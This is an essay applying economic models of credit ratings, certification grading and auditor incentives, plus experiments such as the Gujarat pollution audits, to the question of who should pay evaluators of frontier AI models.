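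For example, suppose the agency's bad signals are right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. The chance of exposure is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, so the agency will lie for any fee above 18% of the value of its future business. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad investments default, the threshold falls to 4.5%. The deterrent also varies over time because the value of a reputation depends on fee income and on competition for analysts (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*).

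Ratings inflation also depends on investors who take every rating at face value. Other investors in the model understand the agency's incentives and ignore a rating it had reason to inflate. If all investors did this, an inflated rating would be worthless and no issuer would buy one. The agency stays honest when few investors are trusting, or when it has a valuable reputation and a good chance of losing it by inflating ratings. It is most likely to inflate ratings for large or repeat clients, as in the calculation above.

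Paying only for published verdicts also invites ratings shopping, in which a seller seeks several verdicts and publishes the favourable ones. Even honest evaluators cannot prevent this. If each wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a developer that tries five of them has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a wide range of conditions, the market works better with one rating agency than with two, although two could in principle tell investors more.

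Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that shopping for ratings can bias the published ones even if every rating agency is honest and unbiased. Suppose a product is worth 100 and each rater independently overestimates or underestimates it by the same amount, with equal probability. A seller who gets two ratings and publishes the higher one will publish an overestimate three times in four. If the product is simple and the raters err by 2, the published rating averages 101. If it is complex and they err by 20, the average is 110, or 115 if the seller picks the highest of three ratings.

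In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, sellers of simple products rarely shop for ratings. A second rating that agrees with the first makes buyers more certain and willing to pay more, so the seller publishes both. Above some level of complexity, hiding the worse rating becomes more profitable. Buyers who knew this would discount the ratings they saw, as buyers do in Farhi and colleagues' model. Skreta and Veldkamp's buyers are misled because they learned to trust ratings when products were simpler and have not noticed the change.

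Frontier models are among the most complex products, and two competent evaluators can easily disagree about what a skilled user could do with one. The bias should therefore be large where developers can collect verdicts privately and smaller where they must name their evaluator before the work begins.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried to address these problems through an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for them. Shopping stops only if agencies must publish every rating an issuer requests. An agency that gets the same fee for good and bad work may also invest less in its methods, so Bolton and colleagues recommend overseeing those too.

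In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find that reputation alone can keep a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. A good reputation is valuable partly because it lets the agency profit from inflated ratings later, so an evaluator's long record of honesty is less reassuring than it sounds.

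By this reasoning, a large consultancy such as Accenture has an advantage over a small firm that works only on frontier AI, because a scandal would endanger the consultancy's other business. The advantage disappears if the developer, or a company allied with it, is also a big customer of that other business. Mathis and colleagues propose "platform pays", an arrangement in which the issuer no longer chooses the agency.

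### The case for letting the seller pay

Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that buyers would know less if they, rather than sellers, paid certifiers, even though this might keep sellers from corrupting certifiers.

For example, suppose a quarter of products are good, worth 10 to a buyer and costing 5 to make. The rest are worth 2 and cost nothing to make. Without a certifier, buyers offer the average value, 4, and nobody makes good products. If sellers can pay for an honest inspection, every seller with a good product buys one and charges 10. Buyers infer that uncertified products are bad and pay 2 for them. Buyers then know the quality of every product, although the certifier inspected only a quarter of them.

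If buyers pay for inspections instead, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, because the seller never had the chance to get one. Good sellers ask a price of 6, and some bad sellers copy them. Buyers check just often enough to make copying barely worthwhile. If they checked every time, bad sellers would stop copying and checking would waste money. When inspections cost the certifier nothing and it maximizes profit, a third of bad sellers ask 6, so half the products at that price are bad. Buyers check two-thirds of the products at that price. The certifier sets its fee to keep buyers as uncertain as possible, because that is when they pay most for an inspection. It would still earn more by selling inspections to sellers.

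This result assumes that the certifier is honest, the seller knows the product's quality, and certification is voluntary. These are strong assumptions, and AI evaluation meets none of them fully. Developers know only part of what their models can do. And once six companies have all promised to hire auditors, outsiders can learn little about any one of them from the fact that it did. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out capture because it depends on the details of each market. They note that a seller with a bad product would like to bribe the certifier no matter who hired it, so changing the payer may not remove the temptation. In their view, moving to buyer-paid ratings makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when the seller pays.

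Stahl and Strausz also assume that the certifier charges at least what its work costs. If donors or taxpayers cover enough of that cost, buyer certification can be the better system, because bad sellers behave when they know that buyers can check cheaply, and buyers then need to check only occasionally. Their examples are Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany, which all sell test results to consumers and have charitable or government support. Some of the most prominent AI evaluators also rely on donations or taxes, so this exception covers them.

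*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) gives another reason to let the seller pay. In its model, a company's value depends partly on its managers' effort and partly on circumstances nobody knows in advance. Investors can work out how much effort to expect, so they pay only for information about the circumstances. A manager who may have to sell his shares early wants a rating that also reflects his effort, because he can then profit from working harder. Ratings that companies buy therefore encourage effort but are worse than investor-bought ratings at describing how things turned out. The threat of a rival rater is enough to weaken this incentive. Similarly, an AI developer might pay an evaluator to certify its safety work, while an investor interested only in the finished model would not. But the model assumes that raters are honest, so although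 it shows what society would lose by abolishing seller-paid ratings, it is little help in judging whether those ratings are trustworthy.

Skreta and Veldkamp find that buyer-paid certification would reduce the bias from ratings shopping but could destroy the market for ratings, because each investor would rather read a report that someone else had bought. Rating agencies sold their reports to investors until the early 1970s, when photocopiers made the reports easy to share.

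### When the danger falls on outsiders

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the usual example of a trustworthy certifier funded by sellers' fees. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid for the damage from fires caused by faulty wiring. In 1935, according to Xu and colleagues, it reorganised as a nonprofit and began charging manufacturers, but its mark kept its good reputation.

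Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, attributes this to who bears the harm. A faulty toaster usually endangers the person who bought it, so customers want a safety mark they can trust, and manufacturers pay for rigorous tests to earn one. Much of the danger from frontier AI, by contrast, falls on people who aren't customers, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a strict evaluation and developers have little reason to buy one.

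UL's other advantage is its large number of clients. Barnett reports that in 2009 it tested almost 90,000 products and that more than 66,000 manufacturers used its mark. If all these manufacturers were equally valuable to UL, the condition pN > 1 would hold even if only one false pass in 66,000 came to light. UL might therefore have stayed honest even if its customers had cared much less about safety. Evaluators of frontier AI have neither advantage.

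Harm to outsiders also weakens the punishment for a false pass. The five-client example assumed that exposure would destroy the business. But customers whom the failure did not hurt may carry on as before. If exposure costs the evaluator only a fraction d of its business, honesty requires

p × d × N > 1.

With five clients and d at one half, honesty is more profitable than lying only if the chance of exposure exceeds 40%. If d is one fifth instead, honesty is no more profitable than lying even when exposure is certain.

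Weil's argument is weaker when a government reads the report, because governments answer to voters, who may be among the victims. Business customers also care about some of the same failures as outsiders do, since a model that escapes its controls could damage their own systems. Harm to outsiders therefore undermines the reputation argument most when a developer hires an evaluator mainly to win customers, and least when it hires one to satisfy a regulator that would stop accepting a discredited evaluator's reports.

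### Punishing and rewarding evaluators

A law could penalize auditors for the false statements they miss. Xu and colleagues find that this has little effect if companies must have an audit and auditors compete until they make no profit. If one audit in fifty led to a $10 million penalty, every auditor would add $200,000 to its fee. Every company would pay the same increase whether its accounts were true or false, so the penalty would give no company a reason to become more honest. Punishing the managers who make false statements does deter them, because honest managers avoid the punishment.

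Liability also works poorly with flat fees. An auditor that is liable for a false pass but not a false fail takes a risk with every approval, and Xu and colleagues find that good reporting then requires a fee that depends on the verdict, if only implicitly. Cuomo's upfront fees were meant to remove that link between fee and verdict. The result about penalties may not carry over fully to frontier AI, where evaluators are few and could charge careless developers more than careful ones, which would give developers a reason to take care.

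Governments can also reward good auditing. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market with 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, in which every company must have an auditor. Auditors choose whether to invest in good tests. Companies see their auditor's choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch ends up discouraging them from investing in good tests. Suppose good tests cost an auditor 1 and a catch earns it 3. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while an auditor that never invested loses nothing. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor unless the government finds that the auditor missed something it should have caught. If the payment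 is 3 and the government discovers half of all misses, a good auditor keeps 3 − 1 = 2, while a bad auditor with an unsafe client can expect 1.5.

This scheme pays auditors for deterrence, which a count of dangerous findings would not measure. But it works only if the government can discover what auditors missed, and an AI company that hides a problem from its auditor may well hide it from the government too. Bova and colleagues also warn that if the risks turn out to be low, encouraging auditors may slow companies down for little benefit.

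### Predictions for each kind of payer

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees should be most lenient with its largest client, and more lenient in its wording than in its formal verdicts. Adding evaluators should make published results more favourable, unless developers have to disclose every evaluation they begin. The clearest test would compare how the same evaluator treats clients that supply different shares of its income.

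A donor-funded evaluator should face similar pressure from developers that control access, but less of it, especially if its agreements let it announce a refusal. It should be most critical when it tests released models without permission. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) find that rating agencies can gain a reputation for honesty by publishing unfavourable ratings that nobody requested, though agencies can also threaten to publish such ratings to extract higher fees. An evaluator that charges nothing has less reason to make that threat. However, donors who give because they think AI is dangerous may reward alarming results, which would push errors in the opposite direction from developer pressure.

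A government-funded institute doesn't have to fear losing a client, but it still needs developers to grant it access where their cooperation is voluntary. Its rigor should therefore depend on its legal powers as well as its budget. If its funding depends on how many dangers it uncovers, it may look least useful when developers have started to act responsibly.

Reports that readers pay for should be less biased, but there would probably be too few of them, and they should focus on dangers to the readers themselves. An insurer whose policy covers harm to strangers has a stronger interest in their safety, because it loses money when an evaluator underestimates the risk. It should therefore pay for accuracy about accidents it can afford to cover. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer.

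## Theory of when pass/fail grades tell the public more than exact scores

The certifiers discussed so far issue coarse grades because they earn more that way, because sellers choose the test, or because sellers have less reason to bribe them for a vague certificate. A certifier with none of these reasons may still do best to withhold detail. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen study one that wants only to inform the public, as a nonprofit might. It measures quality perfectly and could publish every score, but it cannot force sellers to take part. The seller of a middling product may prefer no certificate to one that shows its exact quality. He may take part if a pass groups him with better sellers, and the public then learns something about a product it would otherwise have known nothing about.

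### Exact scores against a single pass mark

Suppose the quality of AI models is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own model's quality, and buyers pay what they expect a model to be worth. The evaluator charges no fee, but taking part costs the developer an amount c, which covers its spending, staff time and the risk that secrets leak.

If the evaluator publishes exact scores, a developer with quality q keeps q − c. Developers below some cutoff x stay out, and buyers pay x/2 for their models, the average of that group. The developer at the cutoff does equally well either way, so

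x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

When taking part costs c = 0.2, only models worth more than 0.4 get scores. The developer of a model worth 0.35 would keep 0.15 after paying, but it can get 0.2 by staying out.

If the evaluator reports only whether a model is above 0.5, models that pass are worth 0.75 on average and the rest 0.25. A pass therefore adds 0.5 to the price, and every developer that can pass applies as long as c is at most 0.5. The others know they would fail and don't apply.

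To compare the two schemes, Harbaugh and Rasmusen take the gap between each model's true quality and the buyers' estimate, square it, and average over all models. The result is the variance that remains after buyers have seen the grades. With no grades at all it is 1/12, or 0.083. A group of models spread evenly over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12. Exact scores leave buyers uncertain only about the models below 2c, so the average is

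2c × (2c)²/12 = 2c³/3.

The pass mark creates two groups, each ½ wide, and leaves (½)²/12 = 1/48, or 0.021, whatever the cost.

At c = 0.2, exact scores leave a variance of 0.005, and the public clearly learns more from them than from pass/fail grades. At c = 0.4, only models above 0.8 get scores, so exact scores leave a variance of 0.043, about twice as much as pass/fail grades. The public learns more from pass/fail grades once the cost exceeds about 0.315.

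### Exact scores for the best models only

An evaluator can do better by combining pass/fail grades and exact scores than by using either alone. If taking part costs c = 0.2, it can give models between 0.2 and 0.4 a pass without a score and publish exact scores for those above 0.4. Models with only a pass sell for 0.3 and uncertified ones for 0.1, so the difference just covers the cost. Developers of models above 0.4 have more to gain from taking part than under exact scores alone, because staying out now brings in only 0.1.

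| Cost of taking part | Exact scores | Pass mark at 0.5 | Bare pass, then exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0053 | 0.0208 | 0.0013 |
| 0.4 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen call the mixture an "honors" scheme. They prove that exact scores for everyone are never the most informative choice if taking part costs anything, and that the best scheme is always either honors or plain pass/fail. For example, if an evaluator that gives exact scores at c = 0.2 adds a bare pass for models between 0.39 and 0.40, buyers price those models at 0.395 instead of 0.2, the average of the uncertified group. Buyers' error on those models falls from almost 0.2 to at most 0.005, and no other model's score becomes less exact. If quality is not uniform, the evaluator may have to move some exactly scored models into the pass group to keep it attractive, but a small enough change still gives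 buyers more information overall.

Pass/fail grades can inform the public more than exact scores when weak models are common and taking part is expensive. For example, if the number of models at each quality falls steadily to zero as quality rises from 0 to 1, the most informative pass mark is 0.38. Models that pass are worth 0.588 on average and the others 0.176, so developers will pay up to 0.412 to take part. If taking part costs that much and the evaluator starts publishing exact scores above 0.9, the best models no longer raise the average value of a bare pass, which drops to 0.579, and developers with models just above the pass mark leave.

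Exact scores can also leave every developer unwilling to take part. If the number of models instead rises steadily with quality, the average model is worth 0.67, and buyers who have seen no scores will pay that. If taking part costs 0.4, even the developer of a perfect model would keep only 0.6 after publishing its score, so nobody takes part. Developers would still take part with a pass mark of 0.2, because models that pass would sell for 0.69 and the rest for 0.13, a difference larger than the cost.

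Several coarse grades make sense when buyers already expect some sellers to be better than others. The LEED label for green buildings has four levels: Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. A builder with a good reputation gains little from Silver, but one with a poor reputation might pay for it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that letter grades without exact scores are sometimes the most informative scheme for such a market.

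### How large the cost is for a frontier developer

The cost c is what a developer spends to take part, divided by the difference in price between the best and the worst model. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $40 million, mostly through delay and precautions against leaks. If the safest possible model would earn $4 billion more than the least safe, c is 0.01. Exact scores would then keep out only the bottom 2% of models, so the argument for coarse grades would apply only to those models. But if customers care little about dangers to other people, safety might add only $100 million to a model's earnings. Then c is 0.4, and pass/fail is the better of the two simple schemes. The case for coarse grades is therefore stronger when the market pays less for safety.

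Lowering the cost of taking part may work better than improving the grading scheme. The uncertainty left by exact scores depends on the cube of the cost, so halving c from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces that uncertainty from 0.0053 to 0.0007, which is less than the honors scheme leaves at the original cost. A government could help by paying for staff time or providing a secure place to run the tests.

This economic model represents quality as a single number. In a 2014 draft of *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen warned that it does not suit products that should fail for any single flaw, such as containing a hazardous chemical. Dangerous AI abilities seem similar, so the theory is a better guide to grading each danger separately than to giving an AI model one overall grade.

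### Developers that do not know their own score

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that sellers know exactly how they will score, but a frontier developer may avoid testing because it fears an unexpectedly bad result. A test that sometimes fails good models can ease that fear by making failure less damaging. Suppose half of all models are safe. If a model fails a perfect test, buyers know it is unsafe. But if a test passes only half of the safe models and no unsafe ones, a third of the models that fail are safe. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite Frank Rosar and Elisabeth Schulte, who found that a pass/fail test that never passes a bad product is often the most informative one when sellers are unsure of their quality and dislike risk.

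Asseyer and Weksler arrive at something close to the honors scheme when sellers know nothing about their quality and must buy the test from a profit-seeking certifier. For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to buyers, and is worth 60% as much to an owner who keeps it. The certifier earns the most from an exact test by pricing it so that about 82% of owners buy it. Many of them then hide bad results, so buyers can't tell their assets from untested ones, and the remaining variance in asset value is 0.030. If a regulator makes the certifier report all results below 0.6 as one grade, assets with that grade sell for 0.3, which is also what an untested asset is worth to an owner who keeps it. The certifier no longer gains by leaving some owners untested, so it sells to all of them. The variance falls to 0.018, although the test is less precise.

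### Other reasons to publish less

Some readers need only a yes or no. An agency that buys any model scoring above 0.6 gains nothing from learning whether a model scored 0.7 or 0.9. People also argue that detail confuses the public. Harbaugh and Rasmusen doubt that this explains most coarse grades, because product review websites publish a great deal of detail.

Grades also affect how hard people work. Dubey and Geanakoplos, in *Grading exams* (2010), study students who care about their rank. Suppose a strong student scores between 80 and 90 if she works and between 70 and 80 if she doesn't, while a weaker student scores between 50 and 60 if he works and between 40 and 50 if he doesn't. With exact scores, she always comes first, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher instead gives an A for 85 or above, a B for 50 to 85 and a C below 50, both do. When both work, she gets an A half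 the time, and otherwise they tie. If only she stops working, they always tie, and if only he stops, he always loses. The A must be hard enough for her to miss it sometimes, because otherwise he would lose even when he worked. This fits the paper's finding that the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top students. Developers competing to be known as the safest might respond similarly.

Money can have the same effect as rank. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2024) studies sellers who choose their quality and differ in how cheaply they can raise it. Suppose quality q costs a capable developer q² and a weak one 5q². With exact scores, the capable developer chooses 0.5 and the weak one 0.1. If the evaluator instead sets a pass mark just below 1, the capable developer raises quality to the mark, because it still makes a small profit there and a model that fails is worth nothing.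 The weak developer gives up. If 80% of developers are capable, average quality rises from 0.42 to almost 0.8.

If only 20% are capable, the same pass mark raises the average only from 0.18 to about 0.2. Exact scores above a minimum of 0.2 would raise it to 0.26, and two pass marks, at 0.2 and 0.8, would raise it to 0.32. In general, Xiao finds that pass/fail produces the highest average quality when abilities cluster near the top, and exact scores above a minimum produce the highest when abilities cluster around a typical level. Zapechelnyuk had already shown in *Optimal quality certification* (2020) that simple rules of these two kinds work best under standard assumptions.

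Publishing information can do harm. In a review of research on what information to reveal, Kamenica notes that everyone might be better off if a government published only partial information about whether banks are solvent. Exact figures could start a run on a weak bank that would otherwise have recovered. An AI evaluator might similarly avoid publishing instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold methods and examples, but a weaker reason to withhold scores, since knowing that a model scored 73 out of 100 helps an attacker little. Scores become useful if attackers can compare them to find which developer's model has the weakest safeguards.

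### What a coarse grade loses

Readers have different needs, and an exact score lets each apply their own standard. A pass mark of 0.5 is too low for a power company that needs 0.8 and higher than necessary for a game studio that would accept 0.3. The American Economic Association's summary of *Raising the Bar* (2023) reports that consumers gained from stricter certification largely in markets with more complaints. If complaints are a sign that buyers care about quality, a single pass mark won't suit every market.

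A pass mark also gives developers no reason to exceed it. In Xiao's model, every seller in a grade chooses the lowest quality that earns it. With a pass mark of 0.2, the capable developer in the example stops at 0.2, whereas it would have built 0.5 under exact scores. Buyers are not misled, because they know that every certified AI model only just passed. But if the evaluator set the pass mark too low, every certified model is too dangerous, because none exceeds it.

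Crowding is worse when measurements are noisy. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and the test overestimates or underestimates quality by 0.05, with equal probability. A model with a true quality of 0.48 passes half the time, and its developer has a 75% chance of at least one pass in two independent attempts. A mistaken pass can triple the model's price, from 0.25 to 0.75, whereas an error of 0.05 in an exact score would change the price by about 0.05. Readers of exact scores may mistake the gap between 0.71 and 0.73 for a real difference, but publishing a margin of error addresses this and loses less information than a coarse grade would.

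Test errors also affect who applies for certification. According to the summary in Guerra's *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (2001), De and Nabar's 1991 model predicts that some sellers of poor products will apply in the hope of passing by mistake. A more accurate test deters some of them, so a fall in applications can mean that the test has improved.

Developers may also work less hard if luck plays a large part in the result. Hui, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, describe a trade-off for online marketplaces such as eBay. Customer ratings measure what buyers care about but depend partly on things sellers can't control, while records of sellers' own conduct are easier for sellers to influence. An evaluator faces a similar choice between counting the harms a model causes and checking its developer's precautions. Camboni and Carnehl find that the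 best pass/fail test for encouraging investment uses both kinds of measure. A seller passes either by reaching a high standard of results or by reaching a lower one and also showing enough effort. Under such a test, an AI developer with a middling result could pass if it had completed specified safety work, but that work alone would not be enough because it doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Telling public interest from profit

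Lizzeri's profit-seeking monopolist also issues only a pass, and its certificate may look exactly like that of a certifier trying to inform the public. Even proof of a profit motive would not show whether the public is worse off. *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor) finds that credit rating agencies use coarse grades to increase their revenue, but that these may still be the best grades for society. The number of grades also does little to distinguish the two kinds of certifier, since Guerra shows that a monopolist may issue several ordered grades if buyers have rough estimates of their own.

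Better evidence would come from how evaluators respond when taking part costs less. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier gives exact scores to more sellers as the cost falls, and to almost all of them as it approaches zero. A monopolist that charges a flat fee has no such reason to add detail, and might raise its fee instead. If an evaluator also withholds exact scores for models it can test without permission, it cannot be doing so to attract participants, though it might have security reasons.

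Where a certifier sets the bar is also evidence of whether it serves profit or the public. When every product is worth selling, the monopolist in Lizzeri's model passes nearly everyone, while the public-interest certifier in the uniform example passes half. This evidence is weaker if some products are harmful, because the monopolist then also has a reason to exclude many sellers.

A low pass mark may instead mean that sellers chose the test. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the most informative pass mark lies halfway between the price of a product with a pass and the price of one without. Sellers prefer a pass mark equal to the price without a pass. If quality is uniform from 0 to 1 and half of all tests give no usable result, sellers choose a pass mark of 0.41, whereas the most informative one is 0.62. A monopolist certifier sets a higher pass mark than sellers would but also charges a fee,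 which in one of their examples cuts the share of sellers who take the test from 47% to 30%. Outsiders should therefore look at how many developers take part as well as how hard the test is to pass.

Precision does not prove good intentions either, since Asseyer and Weksler's profit-seeking certifier prefers the more precise test.

### When evaluation is compulsory

If every developer must take part, the evaluator no longer needs coarse grades to attract them. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, exact scores then leave no uncertainty, and any coarser scheme loses information. They expect compulsory labels to be more detailed than voluntary ones, and American energy labels fit this pattern.

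The other arguments for coarse grades still apply. Some details would help attackers, and a demanding pass mark might make developers work harder than exact scores would. A law could serve both purposes by setting a minimum standard for release and requiring that exact results go to the regulator and any reader with a good reason to see them. But if the law required an evaluation only at release, a developer could avoid it by keeping the model for its own use.

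A developer that is required to hire an evaluator might also limit its cooperation, handing over documents and limited access to a finished model while keeping its training records and internal tests private. The cost that once discouraged developers from taking part would then discourage them from giving deeper access, and an evaluator might again have to offer a vaguer report to get it. Compulsory evaluation would therefore probably produce exact public grades only if the evaluator can also demand the access it needs.

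## Controlled experiments on auditors and on disclosure

In the models, certifiers weigh keeping a client's favour against the risk of exposure, and readers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Experimenters can test such assumptions by changing one arrangement, such as who chooses the auditor, for some people but not others.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet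 factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, when an honest audit of a typical textile mill cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking the readings at all.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, while the other 240 kept it. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, nearly twice what the other factories reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned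 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit and the engineers 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A bribed certifier in Strausz's model awards the top grade, but these auditors needed to report only a pass, and a narrow one probably attracted less attention.

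The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives a 28% cut for air and water pollutants together. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

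The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were below 1.5 times the limit.

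### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the treatment group got the whole package, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or bonuses. They can rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at factories under the new system. Higher pay alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the extra money would have helped a firm do better work at all its factories.

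The evidence on bonuses is weaker. Reported pollution at the treated factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other factories when the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues think that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or take a bribe, and if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. The condition for honesty in the five-client example, pN > 1, suggests that checks alone could work if the punishment were severe enough. For a team auditing 15 factories a year, the maximum, pN would be 3 if each false report had a 20% chance of exposure and exposure ended the team's business. But the researchers set no penalty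 for inaccuracy in the first year, and under the old system the regulator barely read the reports. Under random assignment, an auditor loses nothing by being honest, because the factory cannot dismiss it.

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. According to J-PAL, the factory still pays for the audit, at a fixed price, but software now picks the auditor. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that India's 2025 national audit rules instead let companies hire their own auditors, though they bar auditors with other financial ties to the company.

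### How people read silence

Unravelling, in which all but the worst sellers disclose, happens only if readers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to test whether they do. A sender with private information either discloses it or says nothing, and a receiver then acts on what he has or hasn't learned. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' stated expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

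The used cars worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000 show how much trusting readers matter. Suppose every owner has a report, but three buyers in four assume that a car without one is average and offer $7,000. The fourth works out which owners are hiding something. If the owners of the two worst cars stay silent, the careful buyer offers $5,000, and a silent owner can expect

¾ × $7,000 + ¼ × $5,000 = $6,500.

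The price buyers pay when an owner says nothing is more than either car is worth, so both owners keep quiet and unravelling stops halfway. In Dye's model, buyers on average pay a fair price for cars whose owners say nothing, but here the trusting buyers overpay by $2,000. Publishing a list of everyone who had an inspection would remove the innocent explanation for silence in Dye's model, which is that the owner had no inspection to report. The list would help less with buyers who don't think about silence at all.

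Practice helps buyers somewhat. In auctions that Forsythe and colleagues ran in 1989, buyers learned to assume the worst about what sellers didn't disclose. But Penczynski and Zhang later found that when competing sellers disclosed more, though still selectively, buyers' bids did not allow for what the sellers had left out. Their experiment more closely resembles a long evaluation report with some results missing.

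Readers of AI evaluations get little practice of this kind. A car buyer finds out about a bad gearbox within months, but someone who isn't suspicious of an unpublished evaluation may never learn what it found. Farhi and colleagues argued that the case for compulsory transparency is stronger if buyers are naive, and these results suggest that many are. Regulators and insurers may well be more suspicious than people playing a short game, so silence should harm a developer more with them than with the general public.

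### Judgment under a conflict of interest

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known they were doing it, but a conflict of interest can also distort an honest person's judgment. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half of them read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who read that the company had hired them approved 29% of its accounts, and the others approved 21%, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Asking auditors to work out their own answer before judging the company's made no detectable difference.

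The effect is small, but the pressure on the auditors was also weak, since nobody's fee or job depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be on guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, they privately estimated the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Agents on a fixed fee were no less biased than agents whose pay depended on the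 deal or on the client's goodwill.

Moore and colleagues conclude that this sort of bias is mostly unconscious, so penalties will do little to prevent it. If so, the calculations about exposure and lost business miss part of the problem, because penalties can't deter an evaluator from a bias she doesn't know she has. But the second experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, too few to show that the form of payment doesn't matter. Its agents had also just argued for one side, which an evaluator is not supposed to do.

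In a third experiment, some agents never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The private estimates of agents who never met their clients leaned toward the client's side by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak support for the worry that embedded evaluators will grow too friendly with their hosts, though months of working alongside them might have a larger effect than a few minutes of conversation.

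### Changing the payer in the laboratory

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, found that auditors in experimental markets compromised their independence significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. By contrast, Bühren and Pleßner (2019), in *Rating Agencies*, found that raters gave comparable ratings whether issuers, investors or only the experimenter paid them. But investors followed the ratings more often when they had to pay for them.

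These results are compatible if the power to dismiss a certifier matters more than where the money comes from. This explanation is only a guess, because the games differ in other ways. Farhi and colleagues made a similar point about why certifiers hide rejections, and it applies to donor-funded AI evaluators too. Changing who pays doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out that investors who have bet on or against a company may prefer a rating that suits their bet.

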